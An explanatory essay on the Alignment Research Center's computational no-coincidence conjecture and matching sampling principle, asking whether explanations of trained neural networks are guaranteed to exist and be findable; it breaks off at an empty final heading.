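# Would a no-coincidence conjecture for random circuits guarantee explanations of trained neural networks?

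## The conjecture for random circuits and the question about trained networks

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is an open statement in theoretical computer science about boolean circuits, the arrangements of simple logical operations that make up computer hardware. Roughly, it says that if a circuit has a property that is far too unlikely to arise by chance, then something in the circuit's structure is responsible, and a fast algorithm can verify this with the help of a short string. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the full statement. ARC does theoretical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and it studies circuits as a step towards explaining the behaviour of trained neural networks. The conjecture defines "unlikely" relative to randomly wired circuits, whereas networks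 are produced by a long optimisation process that favours good performance. So someone could accept the conjecture and still doubt that it is relevant to trained networks.

### Gowers's principle

The idea comes from pure mathematics. *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (Gowers, 2023) examines why mathematicians hold firm opinions on unsettled questions, such as whether π is normal. A number is normal if every sequence of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would in a random string, so each digit appears a tenth of the time and each pair a hundredth of the time. Nobody has proved that π is normal, or even ruled out that all its digits beyond some point are 0s and 1s. Mathematicians are nonetheless extremely confident that it is normal. Gowers justifies this confidence by arguing that any bias in the digits would need a reason, and that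 almost all the reasons he can imagine would make the bias obvious within the first million digits. People have computed 62.8 trillion digits and found no sign of a pattern.

He generalizes the first step into what he calls the no-coincidence principle, that every "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics happens for a reason.

Another of his examples is the number e^(π√163), which equals 262537412640768743.99999999999925… and so is within a million-millionth of a whole number. Number theorists can explain this apparent coincidence by expanding e^(π√163) as a series whose first two terms, 640320³ and 744, are whole numbers and whose remaining terms are all extremely small.

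A reason in this sense need not be a proof. ARC gives the example of Chebyshev's bias, which is that primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave remainder 1. Number theorists have a good heuristic explanation for this, but their only proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved.

Gowers accepts the principle because it has repeatedly held up in mathematical experience, but his wording is too loose to prove or refute. Some of the researchers ARC spoke to shared the intuition and others did not, and there was no obvious way to argue the matter. This was part of why ARC wrote a formal version.

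### Random reversible circuits

A boolean circuit carries bits (0s and 1s) along wires and through gates, each of which computes a small function of the bits that enter it. In a reversible circuit, every gate sends different inputs to different outputs, so it can be run backwards. The same is true of the whole circuit, which therefore rearranges the set of all possible input strings.

ARC's circuits have 3n wires, and its random circuits have n² layers. Each layer randomly divides the wires into n groups of three and applies a gate to each group, chosen uniformly from the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. For n = 10, the circuit has 30 wires, 100 layers and 1,000 gates. ARC thinks the exact way of generating the circuits probably matters little as long as they are deep enough to mix their inputs well.

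The coincidence is a property ARC calls P. A circuit has P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

For n = 10, an input has 30 bits, and fixing the last ten at zero leaves 2^20 = 1,048,576 inputs. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The probability of getting none is roughly (1 − 1/1,024)^1,048,576, or about e^(−1024) ≈ 10^(−445). For general n, the same calculation gives e^(−2^n).

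This idealises a random circuit as a truly random shuffle. Computer scientists conjecture that no efficient test can distinguish random reversible circuits of modest depth from random shuffles. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) cites a proof by Gay and colleagues that the outputs of such circuits are nearly independent. The true share of circuits with P must still be far larger than e^(−2^n), because some circuits have P by design. The simplest has a NOT gate on every wire, so it always turns ten final zeros into ten final ones.

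The case n = 10 illustrates the idea but is too small to support ARC's inference. By a rough count, the recipe can produce about 10^6,400 different circuits at that size, so even if the chance of a circuit having property P is only 10^(−445), many would have it by luck. At n = 20 the chance falls to about 10^(−455,000), while the number of circuits grows only to about 10^56,000, so one would not expect even one of them to have P by luck. If a circuit of that size or larger does have P, luck is a very poor explanation, and ARC infers that the circuit has some special structure.

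The conjecture is that a string can always convey such structure. The full conjecture is that there is an algorithm V, the verifier, which takes as input a reversible circuit C and an advice string π. V would run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. It would also meet two conditions.

- **Completeness clause:** for every circuit C that has property P, there is an advice string, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
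- **Soundness clause:** for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

A verifier could trivially meet the completeness clause by accepting everything, or the soundness clause by rejecting everything. The difficulty is finding one algorithm that meets both. ARC suspects that the advice can be only slightly longer than a description of the circuit. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* gives a slightly weaker version of the conjecture, which applies the 99% only to random circuits that lack P. If P is anywhere near as rare as the calculation suggests, the two versions barely differ.

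Some theory supports the idea that typical random circuits have no structure to report. *Incompressibility and spectral gaps of random circuits* (2024) proves that a random reversible circuit of L three-bit gates on m wires very rarely has an equivalent with fewer than about L/(m³ log m) gates, even when L is exponentially large. But the bound is trivial for ARC's own recipe, because with n³ gates on 3n wires it comes out below a single gate. It becomes informative only for considerably longer circuits.

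### What counts as an explanation

ARC uses "explanation" to mean the advice string, a formal description of structure written for an algorithm to use. This differs from a proof and from what most people would call an explanation.

An advice string only has to give good evidence that a circuit may have P, not prove that it does. ARC's example is a circuit that leaves its first n wires unchanged and scrambles the remaining 2n with no discernible pattern. Only the scrambled part matters, and it has 2^n inputs ending in n zeros, each with a 1 in 2^n chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The probability that none of them does is about 1/e, so about 37% of these circuits have P, and their only notable feature is that the first n wires pass straight through. Since V has to accept every circuit with P, that feature should be enough for it to accept. V will then also accept many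 similar circuits that lack P, which the soundness clause allows because such circuits are a tiny fraction of random ones.

Without the tolerance, the soundness clause would cover 100% of the circuits that lack P, and the conjecture would amount to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever a circuit never outputs 1, there is a short proof of this that a computer can check quickly. Most complexity theorists think that claim is false. To see the connection, suppose D is any ordinary circuit with n input bits. We can build a reversible circuit on three n-bit blocks x, y and z that leaves everything unchanged when D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z when D(x) = 0. This new circuit has P exactly when D never outputs 1. (ARC's footnote states this equivalence backwards, but its conclusion stands.) Certifying P without error is therefore as hard as certifying that an arbitrary circuit never outputs 1.

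Researchers in mechanistic interpretability mostly look for partial descriptions of a neural network's internals that a person can follow. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* instead aims to describe the entire network, and that description could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. ARC does not think it safe to assume that the structures that matter for safety will make sense to humans. It intends to give the explanation to another algorithm, which would use it for tasks such as estimating how often the network does something catastrophic.

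The formal statement does not quite capture all this, because it doesn't require V to treat the string as a description of structure. A cleverly designed verifier might satisfy both clauses in a way that has nothing to do with explanation. ARC acknowledges this, and thinks an unsatisfying reason is more likely to make the conjecture true than false.

### Sampling and mechanistic estimation

Suppose someone wants to know the average output of a network M over all 2^n inputs of n bits. The obvious method is sampling, which means running M on some random inputs and averaging the outputs. A mechanistic estimator instead deduces the average from M's structure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule, described in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen.

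*Competing with sampling* gives an example in which the two methods' estimates differ widely. The only available explanation is a crude argument that M's average output is 0. Both methods run M on the same hundred inputs, and M outputs 1 every time. The sampler's estimate is 1, while the mechanistic estimate is 100/2^n, or about one in ten million for n = 30. The mechanistic method counts the hundred observed 1s but keeps the default value of 0 for every other input, because no structural fact connects those inputs to the ones that were run.

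If M does output 1 everywhere, the sampler is right and the mechanistic estimator is very wrong. ARC accepts this. It believes that a short explanation of the constant output then exists, and that the estimator should return 1 only once it is given that explanation. The example therefore relies on something very like the no-coincidence principle.

The method does better when the crude argument is sound. ARC's example is the average score of the whole numbers up to 2^30, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. A sampler adds up the scores of m of these numbers and divides the sum by m. A mechanistic estimator that starts from the presumption that scores are balanced and unrelated to one another divides the sum by 2^30 instead, so its estimate stays very close to zero. Mathematicians have proved that the scores are balanced, but not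 that they are unrelated. If that presumption failed, ARC would expect there to be an argument showing why, which could be given to the estimator as advice.

Explanations would be useful in practice for estimating the probability of rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need around 10^18 runs to measure the risk. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them. The same post makes a more general claim, called the matching sampling principle, that a mechanistic estimator given a good explanation is at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of compute.

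### Training, and the question for networks

A neural network is like a circuit whose wires carry numbers instead of bits. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Training starts from random weights and searches for weights that give a low loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. In gradient descent, a program works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this with more examples, often for a very large number of steps.

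A trained network is very unlike a random one. ARC gives the example of GPT-4, whose training loss is far lower than that of a network with random weights, and treats this low loss as the surprising property that needs explaining. ARC is confident that an explanation exists because of the general belief behind Gowers's principle. It formulated the conjecture in 2023. In a preface to the forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC said that it had not worked on the conjecture directly for a while, but that its belief in the conjecture was "at least partly load-bearing" for its overall agenda. It added that a refutation might make it give up on explaining networks in this sense and change its research direction.

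Whether the conjecture would guarantee explanations of trained networks depends on three things. One is whether a given network has an explanation at all. Paul Christiano, who wrote *Returning to ARC* in 2026 when he resumed his role as executive director, treats this as a bet that all computational phenomena have good explanations, and thinks the bet is very likely to succeed.

The completeness clause guarantees only that a suitable string exists, not that anyone can find it in a feasible amount of time. An explanation that nobody can find doesn't help make a network safe. ARC is betting that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it was, so that a search comparable to training could turn up the explanation. Christiano calls this bet much riskier and gives it less than even odds.

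Whether a network's behaviour is surprising depends on what it is compared with. ARC first met this problem with circuits. In its first attempt at a formal statement, the coincidence was that an ordinary circuit outputs 1 on every input. But under some of the most natural ways of drawing deep circuits at random, most of them compute a constant function, so this outcome is common. ARC moved to reversible circuits partly for that reason. Random neural networks have a similar problem. Dunbar and Aaronson find that in wide, deep networks, outputs on different inputs become nearly independent for some choices of the nonlinear function and stay correlated for others, including ReLU, one of the most common. Gradient descent then moves the weights away from their random starting point, so a loss that would be very surprising for random weights may be ordinary among networks trained the same way.

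## The view that every surprising property has an explanation, whatever produced it

The simplest argument for extending ARC's belief to neural networks is that a trained network is a mathematical object like any other. Once training stops, its weights are fixed numbers that determine its behaviour on every input, just as the definition of e determines all of its digits. Gowers's principle has no exception for objects produced by optimisation.

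Eric Neyman, who wrote the Alignment Research Center (ARC) post on the conjecture, uses this reasoning to argue that the surprisingly low loss of a trained network must have an explanation. The conjecture about reversible circuits is a precise version of the general belief in one restricted setting, where people can try to refute it, and is not a premise of his argument. Dunbar and Aaronson, who are not at ARC, also treat the conjecture as evidence about AI models. If it is true and someone finds an accurate verifier, they would take this as a sign that rare behaviours create detectable structure. If it is false, they would expect AI models to contain inscrutable circuits.

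An obvious objection is that training is a search, and a search can find a surprising property by luck. Someone who generates a million random bit strings has a good chance of finding one that starts with twenty zeros, but only because they looked at so many. So the argument must include a way to tell when a search could have found a property by luck.

### Hilton's counting rule

Jacob Hilton, also of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposed one in the forum discussion of ARC's post. A commenter had objected that most mathematical facts are arbitrary. If a simple program happens to stop after exactly 100 steps, there is usually no further reason why. Hilton did not claim that facts like this need reasons. Suppose each possibility that takes 10 bits to specify ought to happen 1% of the time. There are 2^10 = 1,024 such possibilities, so we should expect about ten of them to happen by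 chance.

Under Hilton's rule, a coincidence needs a reason only if it is far too unlikely for selection to account for it. Choosing the best of 2^n candidates applies n bits of selection, so the chance of the coincidence in a single random candidate must be far below 2^(−n). For example, searching a million random bit strings applies about 20 bits of selection, which is enough to account for finding one that starts with 20 zeros. If the best string started with 200 zeros, the chance of finding it would be about 2^(−180), and we should suspect that the generator isn't random.

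ARC chose property P to be so rare that, for large enough n, not even one circuit should have it by chance. The completeness clause therefore covers every circuit with P, whether it came from a random draw, an engineer or an adversary.

Before turning to circuits, ARC tried the same idea on graphs, where it is a theorem. The graphs have three groups of n points, and each pair of points from different groups is connected with probability about 1/√n. Such a graph has around n^1.5 triangles, with a standard deviation of around n^0.75. Since there are 2^(3n²) possible graphs, some will have many more triangles than this by luck. ARC therefore sets the threshold for an outrageous coincidence at n^(1.75+ε) triangles, where ε is any positive number, which is about n^(1+ε) standard deviations above the mean. If triangle counts followed a bell curve, the chance of a count that high would be roughly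 e^(−n^(2+2ε)), ignoring constants. For large n, that is too small for even one of the 2^(3n²) graphs to reach the threshold by luck.

ARC found that this problem has a linear-time verifier. For every large enough graph above the threshold, some short advice string makes the verifier accept. For a random graph, the probability that any advice string works tends to zero. The theorem also covers graphs that someone built to contain as many triangles as possible, so here it doesn't matter how the graph was produced. But ARC thinks the theorem is true for a fairly uninteresting reason, which is that triangle counting isn't a rich enough problem. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the theorem to larger polygons and to permanents (a quantity computed from a matrix), and ARC drew the same conclusion about those. Circuits can carry out any computation, so they can contain far more structure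 that is hard to describe.

### Applying the rule to networks

However powerful a training method is, it can only output one of the weight settings the network can hold. If the weights take up k bits of memory, there are 2^k settings, so training can apply at most k bits of selection. This limit allows a rough calculation, which is not ARC's, that treats each weight setting as an independent random function.

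Suppose a network reads 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1, and its average output over all 2^100 inputs is 0.49 instead of 0.5. For a random function, the chance of an average that low is at most exp(−2 × 0.01² × 2^100), or about exp(−2.5 × 10^26), by Hoeffding's inequality. A network with 10^12 bits of weights, about 125 gigabytes, has 2^(10^12) ≈ exp(7 × 10^11) settings. Even multiplied by that number, the chance is negligible, so we shouldn't expect any of the settings to average 0.49 by luck. Luck would become a plausible explanation only at around 4 × 10^26 bits of weights. With 10^12 bits, the luckiest setting would shift the average by only about 5 × 10^(−10).

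Many real weight settings average 0.49, because real networks are not random functions. Someone could also build such a network by hand. These networks are like the circuit made of NOT gates, which has P by design. The claim is that every network with such an average has it for some reason.

The rule gives the opposite answer for memorised data. Suppose someone labels 10,000 inputs by flipping a coin for each, and trains a network with a million bits of weights to reproduce the labels. Each setting has a 2^(−10,000) chance of getting every label right, so about 2^(1,000,000 − 10,000) = 2^990,000 settings do so. The perfect fit calls for no explanation beyond the fact that training looked for it. (The independence assumption matters more here. To rule luck out, it is enough that each setting taken alone behaves like a random function. To conclude that settings with a perfect fit exist, we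 also need different settings to give sufficiently different functions.)

This leaves a gap in the argument from low loss. A loss far below that of one randomly drawn network is surprising by comparison, but Hilton's rule compares it with the best loss over all weight settings. For a large network trained on a small dataset, a very low training loss may not be surprising by that standard.

The gap probably closes for language models trained on enough text. Suppose a model with 10^12 bits of weights predicts a text of 10^12 words and does 10 bits per word better than blind guessing, so it typically gives the right word about a thousand times as much probability. The chance that a random function does this well is at most about 2^(−10^13), which is too small for 10^12 bits of selection to account for. Selection could account for the same performance per word if the text had only 10^10 words.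 Performance on new data can also close the gap. If the million-bit network had learned labels that follow a pattern, and then got 99% of ten million new examples right, the chance that a random function would do this well is about 2^(−9,200,000), far too small for a million bits of selection to account for.

Even when the counting rules out luck, there may be no short, usable explanation. The weights explain everything in one sense, since one could compute the average from them, but for 100-bit inputs this would take 2^100 runs. ARC believes there is always some advice that makes the computation fast, but no counting argument establishes that.

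The commenter who raised the arbitrary facts also cited Gödel's result that some true statements have extremely long proofs in a given formal system. They expected any system of heuristic arguments to have the same weakness, which would leave some coincidences with no explanation short enough to write down. The commenter gave no example of a circuit with property P and no short explanation, but ARC has not proved that none exists.

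ARC's evidence comes from experiments with small reversible circuits. When it drew circuits at random from those that have P, it found that they had very obvious structure that made P true. ARC accepts that these experiments don't settle the question for large circuits, where its confidence rests mostly on the same intuition as Gowers's. It also reports that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

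### The matching sampling principle

One commenter on ARC's post suggested stating the conjecture directly for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The surprising property would be a low average loss on text from some specified random process. A verifier would have to accept every transformer with this property, given suitable advice, while for 99% of random transformers no advice would make it accept.

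The problem is that average loss is easy to estimate by sampling. A verifier could ignore the advice, run the transformer on some random-looking texts and accept if the loss was low. A small number of inputs can be enough to answer a question about an average, contrary to what the commenter thought. ARC had already run into this problem in its first attempt at a conjecture, which was about circuits that output 1 on every input. There too, a verifier could try a few inputs.

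The matching sampling principle (MSP) gets around this by making sampling the standard to match and requiring the estimator to be mechanistic. In the notation of the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, M is an architecture, meaning the layout of a network without its weights, θ is a setting of the weights, and M_θ is the resulting function from n-bit inputs x to numbers. The estimator G receives θ, an advice string π and a tolerance ε, and it returns an estimate of the average of M_θ(x). ARC's first attempt at the principle was that for every architecture there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is a π of length O(|θ|), such that for every ε > 0:

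- G runs in time O((1/ε²) · Time(M_θ)), which is the cost of running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
- G's squared error is at most ε² · Var_x[M_θ(x)], which is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples.
- G is mechanistic.

The notation O(|θ|) means that the advice can be at most a constant multiple of the length of the weights. ARC's practical reason for the limit is that it wants to learn π alongside θ, so updating π should be about as fast as updating θ. ARC also appeals to the no-coincidence principle as a more philosophical reason, since it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have much more non-redundant structure than its own size.

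This version fails because π can contain the answer itself. If the network's average output is 0.49, the advice π can be "0.49", and G can copy it. G is then fast and accurate, but the advice explains nothing. Requiring G to be mechanistic should rule this out, but ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

ARC's repair is to split the input into two parts, a context c and a remainder x. For a chatbot, c might encode the conversation so far and x the random choices that go into the next reply. The estimator now has to estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c, using advice that cannot depend on c. The mainline MSP keeps the limits on running time and on the length of π, and replaces the error condition with

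E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

G's squared error, averaged over contexts, must be no larger than the sampler's. If c has 100 bits, there are 2^100 averages to estimate. π is far too short to list them, so it has to contain information about θ that helps estimate most of them. If c had only ten bits, π could still list all 1,024 answers, so the repair only works for architectures with many possible contexts.

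ARC could not require accuracy on every context c, because c might encode a program that M_θ runs on x. The estimator would then have to be accurate even for the worst-case program, and the advice π could not describe that program because π must be the same for every c.

### What the advice would contain

*Competing with sampling* describes a 100-bit boolean circuit with an average output of about 0.49. A crude method called mean propagation, which estimates how often each gate outputs 1 as if its inputs were independent, gives 0.5. Sampling would reveal the discrepancy after about 10,000 runs. The discrepancy is far too large to be luck, as calculated above, so ARC thinks some structure in the circuit accounts for it, and describes two forms that structure could take.

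One possible cause is that different gates reuse the same inputs. ARC's miniature example is the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃). Each bracket is true 1/4 of the time, so mean propagation multiplies the two and gets 1/16. But the circuit is true when all three bits are 1, which happens 1/8 of the time. The error arises because x₂ appears in both brackets. If something similar causes the 0.49, the advice can identify the shared inputs, and the estimator can correct for them without running the circuit.

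The other is that only the first ten bits affect the output. That leaves 1,024 cases, and the circuit outputs 1 on about 502 of them. If those outputs were coin flips, we would expect 512 ones with a standard deviation of 16, so 502 is unremarkable, whereas an average of 0.49 would be almost impossible for a random function of all 100 bits. The advice only has to convey that the other 90 bits don't matter. It doesn't include the 49%, which ARC counts as part of the circuit's unexplainable randomness. The estimator finds that figure by running the circuit on all 1,024 cases.

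If the time limit allows only 512 runs, ARC's estimator checks 512 of the cases and counts the rest as half ones and half zeros. If the outputs are like coin flips, its expected squared error is about a quarter of the error from 512 random samples. This modest improvement is why ARC only claims to match sampling in general. ARC expects to do much better on trained networks because they have more structure.

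These examples make the no-coincidence idea more plausible for networks, because they show that an explanation can leave out some details as long as ordinary luck could account for the rest. The estimator can deal with those details by running the network. But the examples are very easy cases that ARC chose as illustrations, and they are no evidence that the structure in a large trained network would fit into a string of length O(|θ|).

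### Weights of any origin

The mainline MSP covers every setting of θ, including random weights, the weights that gradient descent finds, and weights that an adversary picks to be as difficult as possible. If the principle is true, it applies directly to trained networks, with no further argument needed to extend it from random ones.

ARC also considers an even more general case, in which the architecture is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The parameters θ are then the program, which ARC stops after a million steps to avoid complications from running time. In this case the MSP amounts to the claim that one estimator works for every program, given the right advice. ARC points out that solving this case would solve the MSP for every other architecture, because any network can be rewritten as a program only a constant amount longer than its weights.

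ARC's belief about networks follows from a belief about all computation, which makes it easier to challenge. A family of contrived programs with no adequate advice would refute the mainline MSP, even if training never produced anything like them. Trained networks might still have explanations in that case, but the argument for that would have to rely on something specific to training.

The claim is also only that π exists, and it doesn't include a way to find it. If someone picked the weights because they were lucky, ARC allows π to include that fact without a way to check it.

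Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) make a more recent and broader conjecture in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure, not only sampling. They call this bold. In their example, it would imply that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of the networks' strategies.

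But Wu and colleagues require the method to receive the training trajectory or selection process behind any parameters involved, which the mainline MSP does not. Their results are for networks with random weights. They list trained and adversarially chosen networks as open problems, and think both will probably require access to the process that produced the weights.

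## The view that the training run can supply the explanation

Under the mainline matching sampling principle (MSP), every setting of the weights has an explanation π, but the principle gives no way to find one. For a network with 10^12 bits of weights, π could be a string of similar length, far too long to find by trying strings one at a time. Gradient descent finds good weights by making many small improvements. ARC hopes that a second process could run alongside training and build π in the same gradual way, adding to it whenever an update adds structure to the weights.

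### Why explaining might cost about as much as training

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* sets out an early form of the argument. It assumes that researchers have worked out what counts as an explanation and have an algorithm that scores candidates. Finding an explanation is then a search problem, like finding good weights, and we can compare how much computation the two searches take.

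Suppose π takes no more bits to write down than the weights do. If someone found the weights by trying random settings, a random search for π should take no longer. Nobody trains large networks like this, so ARC also considers local search, in which a program tries small random changes to the weights and keeps those that lower the loss. For the argument to work here, every change the program keeps must have a matching correction to the explanation, no larger than the change itself, that keeps the explanation good. Gradient descent is harder to analyse, but ARC thinks an argument that works for local search could very plausibly cover it too.

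Following training from the start could make π easier to find. Suppose, for illustration, that training consists of 1,000 improvements, each of which takes 20 bits to specify. The program has to try about 2^20, or a million, changes to find each one, so training takes about a billion tries. An explainer that corrects π after every improvement, using at most 20 bits each time, also needs about a billion tries. An explainer that starts from the finished network might have to find all 20,000 bits of π together, which could take up to 2^20,000 tries. A cleverer method might do much better, but the argument doesn't guarantee it.

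The assumption about length fails in some simple cases. ARC's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but a correlation between cells might depend on how one particular pattern of 250 cells behaves. An explanation that specifies this pattern would then be longer than the rules.

ARC's way around this uses gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. Gliders can cause a strong correlation only if the grid is large enough for them to keep appearing by chance, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should also find them. ARC therefore conjectured a looser bound, that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the model and running it. It called this plausible and knew of no clear counterexample, but had no strong argument that the bound holds in the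 worst case.

The same post gives a reason to worry if the conjecture is false, though this is not evidence that it is true. A network that predicts what a security camera will show may predict a smiling face because it represents a person standing there, or because it represents someone tampering with the camera. An explanation has to be specific enough to distinguish the two cases. If nobody can find such an explanation efficiently, it may also be infeasible to train a classifier that distinguishes them, even with perfect labels. ARC would consider that a deeper problem for alignment, because developers could not reliably select good actions.

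Christiano's more recent argument, in *Returning to ARC*, draws on the history of mathematics. Mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand, and they have reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complex phenomena, so perhaps it could find their explanations too, if researchers knew how to set up the search. Christiano describes this as a bold hypothesis about how the effort of finding phenomena and the effort of explaining them grow.

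That history is better evidence that explanations exist than that they are easy to find. Someone with a table of primes could notice Chebyshev's bias in an afternoon, but explaining it takes much more advanced number theory. ARC's purposes would still be served if explaining a pattern took a constant multiple of the effort of noticing it. If that multiple grew with the complexity of the phenomenon, explaining a large network could take far more compute than training it. This fits with Christiano giving the bet less than even odds.

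### The train-and-explain version

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* turns this hope into a second form of the MSP, which ARC calls the "train and explain" formulation. This formulation adds two algorithms to the mainline version. The training algorithm T takes a seed s of r random bits and outputs the weights θ = T(s). If T is gradient descent, the seed determines the random starting weights and choice of examples at each step. The explaining algorithm E takes the same seed, so it can follow everything T does, and outputs the explanation π = E(s).

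The claim is that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every training algorithm T there is an explaining algorithm E with Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)), such that for every ε > 0:

- G runs in time O((1/ε²) · Time(M_θ)).
- G's error satisfies 𝔼_{c,s}[(G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − 𝔼_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · 𝔼_{c,s}[Var_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)]].
- G is mechanistic.

Here 𝔼 denotes an average, and E is still the algorithm. As before, c is the context and x is the rest of the input. G has the same time limit as in the mainline version and still has to match sampling. E must now produce π in at most a constant multiple of the training time. There is no longer a separate limit on the length of π, so only E's time limit restricts it.

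The same G has to work for every training method T, but E can depend on T. The principle is only a claim that E exists, so researchers would still have to invent it. They would have to do this only once for each training method, and could then use E on every network that the method produces.

The error is an average over seeds as well as contexts, so π can be bad for a few training runs. Suppose the network's output is yes or no, with each equally likely, and G has time for 10,000 runs of the network. The variance is 1/4, so G's average squared error can be at most 0.000025. An estimate that is wrong by 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25, so G can make mistakes this large in at most one training run in 10,000, even if it is perfect in all the others. The guarantee is about a training method, so any particular network could be an exception.

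ARC works on three versions of the estimation problem:

- Random instances, where someone draws the weights at random and G has to match sampling on average without any advice.
- Worst-case instances, where an adversary can choose the weights but G receives the most helpful π.
- Trained instances, where a learning algorithm produces the weights and another algorithm learns π in parallel, with the same compute budget.

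The train-and-explain version covers all of these cases, depending on the choice of T. If T just outputs random weights, E has no time for any interesting computation and π is effectively empty. If T and E both have unlimited computing power, T can search every setting of the weights for the one that is hardest for G, and E can search every string for the best advice. This special case is the mainline MSP. Ordinary training falls between these extremes. ARC has solved several random instances, and its first serious attempt at trained ones uses a two-layer network in which training changes only the second layer.

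More generally, ARC expects that for any limit on T's time or memory, some E can find an adequate explanation within the same limit. Suppose training makes a million updates to a trillion weights. Saving every version of the weights would mean storing 10^18 numbers, about a million times as many as the network has. The memory limit would therefore prevent E from saving the whole run and analysing it later. E would have to extract the structure during training, or use the seed to repeat parts of the run.

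Access to training also helps when the weights are the result of luck. Suppose T tries many random settings and keeps one whose average output is much higher than its structure would suggest. E can follow this search and record in π that the output is high by chance. G has no quick way to check this, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks G doesn't need one, because the principle already guarantees accuracy on average over seeds. In the mainline version, ARC expects that checkable advice would require G to run |θ| times as long. With 10^12 bits of weights, that is a trillion times as long, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible.

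If E takes as long as T, training and explaining a network takes twice as long as training it alone. ARC describes this as an alignment tax of 100%, where an alignment tax is the extra resources needed to make an AI system safe, and considers it a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. The 100% figure illustrates what success might look like; nobody has measured it. The notation O(Time(T)) allows any constant factor, so an explainer that took fifty times as long as training would also satisfy the principle, with a tax of 5,000%. Running G afterwards takes additional time.

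### The seed as an explanation

There is an obvious shortcut. E already has the seed, so it could copy the seed and the program for T into π and stop. Together these determine every weight in the network. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer discusses AlphaZero, a neural network that learned to play board games without any training examples. A short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, plus a random seed, is enough in principle to reconstruct it. (For a language model, the description would also have to include the training text.)

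The problem is the time it takes to use this description. G already has the weights, so the recipe helps only if G can extract information from it. The one method that always works is to follow the recipe, which means repeating the whole training run.

G could rarely repeat the training run, according to a rough calculation that is not ARC's. Language models process text in pieces called tokens, and running the network on one token is a forward pass. Training on a token takes about as much compute as three forward passes, one to compute the output and roughly two more to work out how to adjust the weights. A training run on 10^12 tokens therefore takes as much compute as about 3 × 10^12 forward passes. Leaving out constant factors, G has time for 1/ε² forward passes, so it can repeat training only if ε is below 1/√(3 × 10^12), or about 6 × 10^(−7).

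With that much computing time, a sampler could estimate the frequency of an event with probability near one half to within about three parts in ten million. Few people would need such precision, and the principle also requires G to match sampling when ε is 0.1 and G has time for only a hundred runs. If every input is 1,000 tokens long, each run takes 1,000 forward passes and the threshold for ε rises to about 2 × 10^(−5), which is still very small.

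For smaller values of ε, the seed is almost as good as any other explanation, because G could obtain π by repeating the training run with E running alongside. This may be worthwhile for very rare events, such as the earlier catastrophe with three independent conditions, because repeating the training takes far less computation than sampling would. But G could do this only if someone had already invented E, since repeating a training run doesn't explain it. E improves on the seed alone by doing the work once, during training, so that G doesn't have to repeat it for every estimate.

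The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a possible approach to the MSP that rules out the seed by limiting the time allowed to construct the weights θ. ARC treats θ as a program and calls it *efficiently compressible* if a significantly shorter program can construct θ in time O(|θ|) and then run it. This allows only a constant number of steps for each bit of θ. Training uses essentially every weight in each of its 3 × 10^12 forward passes, so constructing θ from the seed exceeds the limit by a factor of around a trillion.

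ARC's approach would start with an estimator that needs no advice and works whenever θ is not efficiently compressible. For other weights, π would be an efficient compression of θ. G would check that π reconstructs θ and apply the same estimator to π. For example, suppose the second half of a network's weights is an exact copy of the first half. An estimator designed for random weights would treat the two halves as unrelated and could get the average output badly wrong. The compressed version contains one half and an instruction to copy it, so the estimator can take the repetition into account.

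This view depends on the idea that any structure that could mislead the estimator also makes the weights compressible. It also requires E to find the compression while T is finding the weights. ARC thinks the approach is worth exploring but does not know whether E would have enough time.

Winer suggests using several descriptions of the network that run at different speeds. The advice for AlphaZero might consist of the short program that trains it, a longer program that produces the same network faster, a still longer and faster one, and so on. An estimator could then presumably use whichever programs it had time to run. The seed would be the slowest description, and the full list of weights, which needs no unpacking, would be the fastest. Any useful explanation would have to come from the programs in between, and Winer says that ARC's ideas about this part of its agenda are still half-baked.

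### What goes into the explanation

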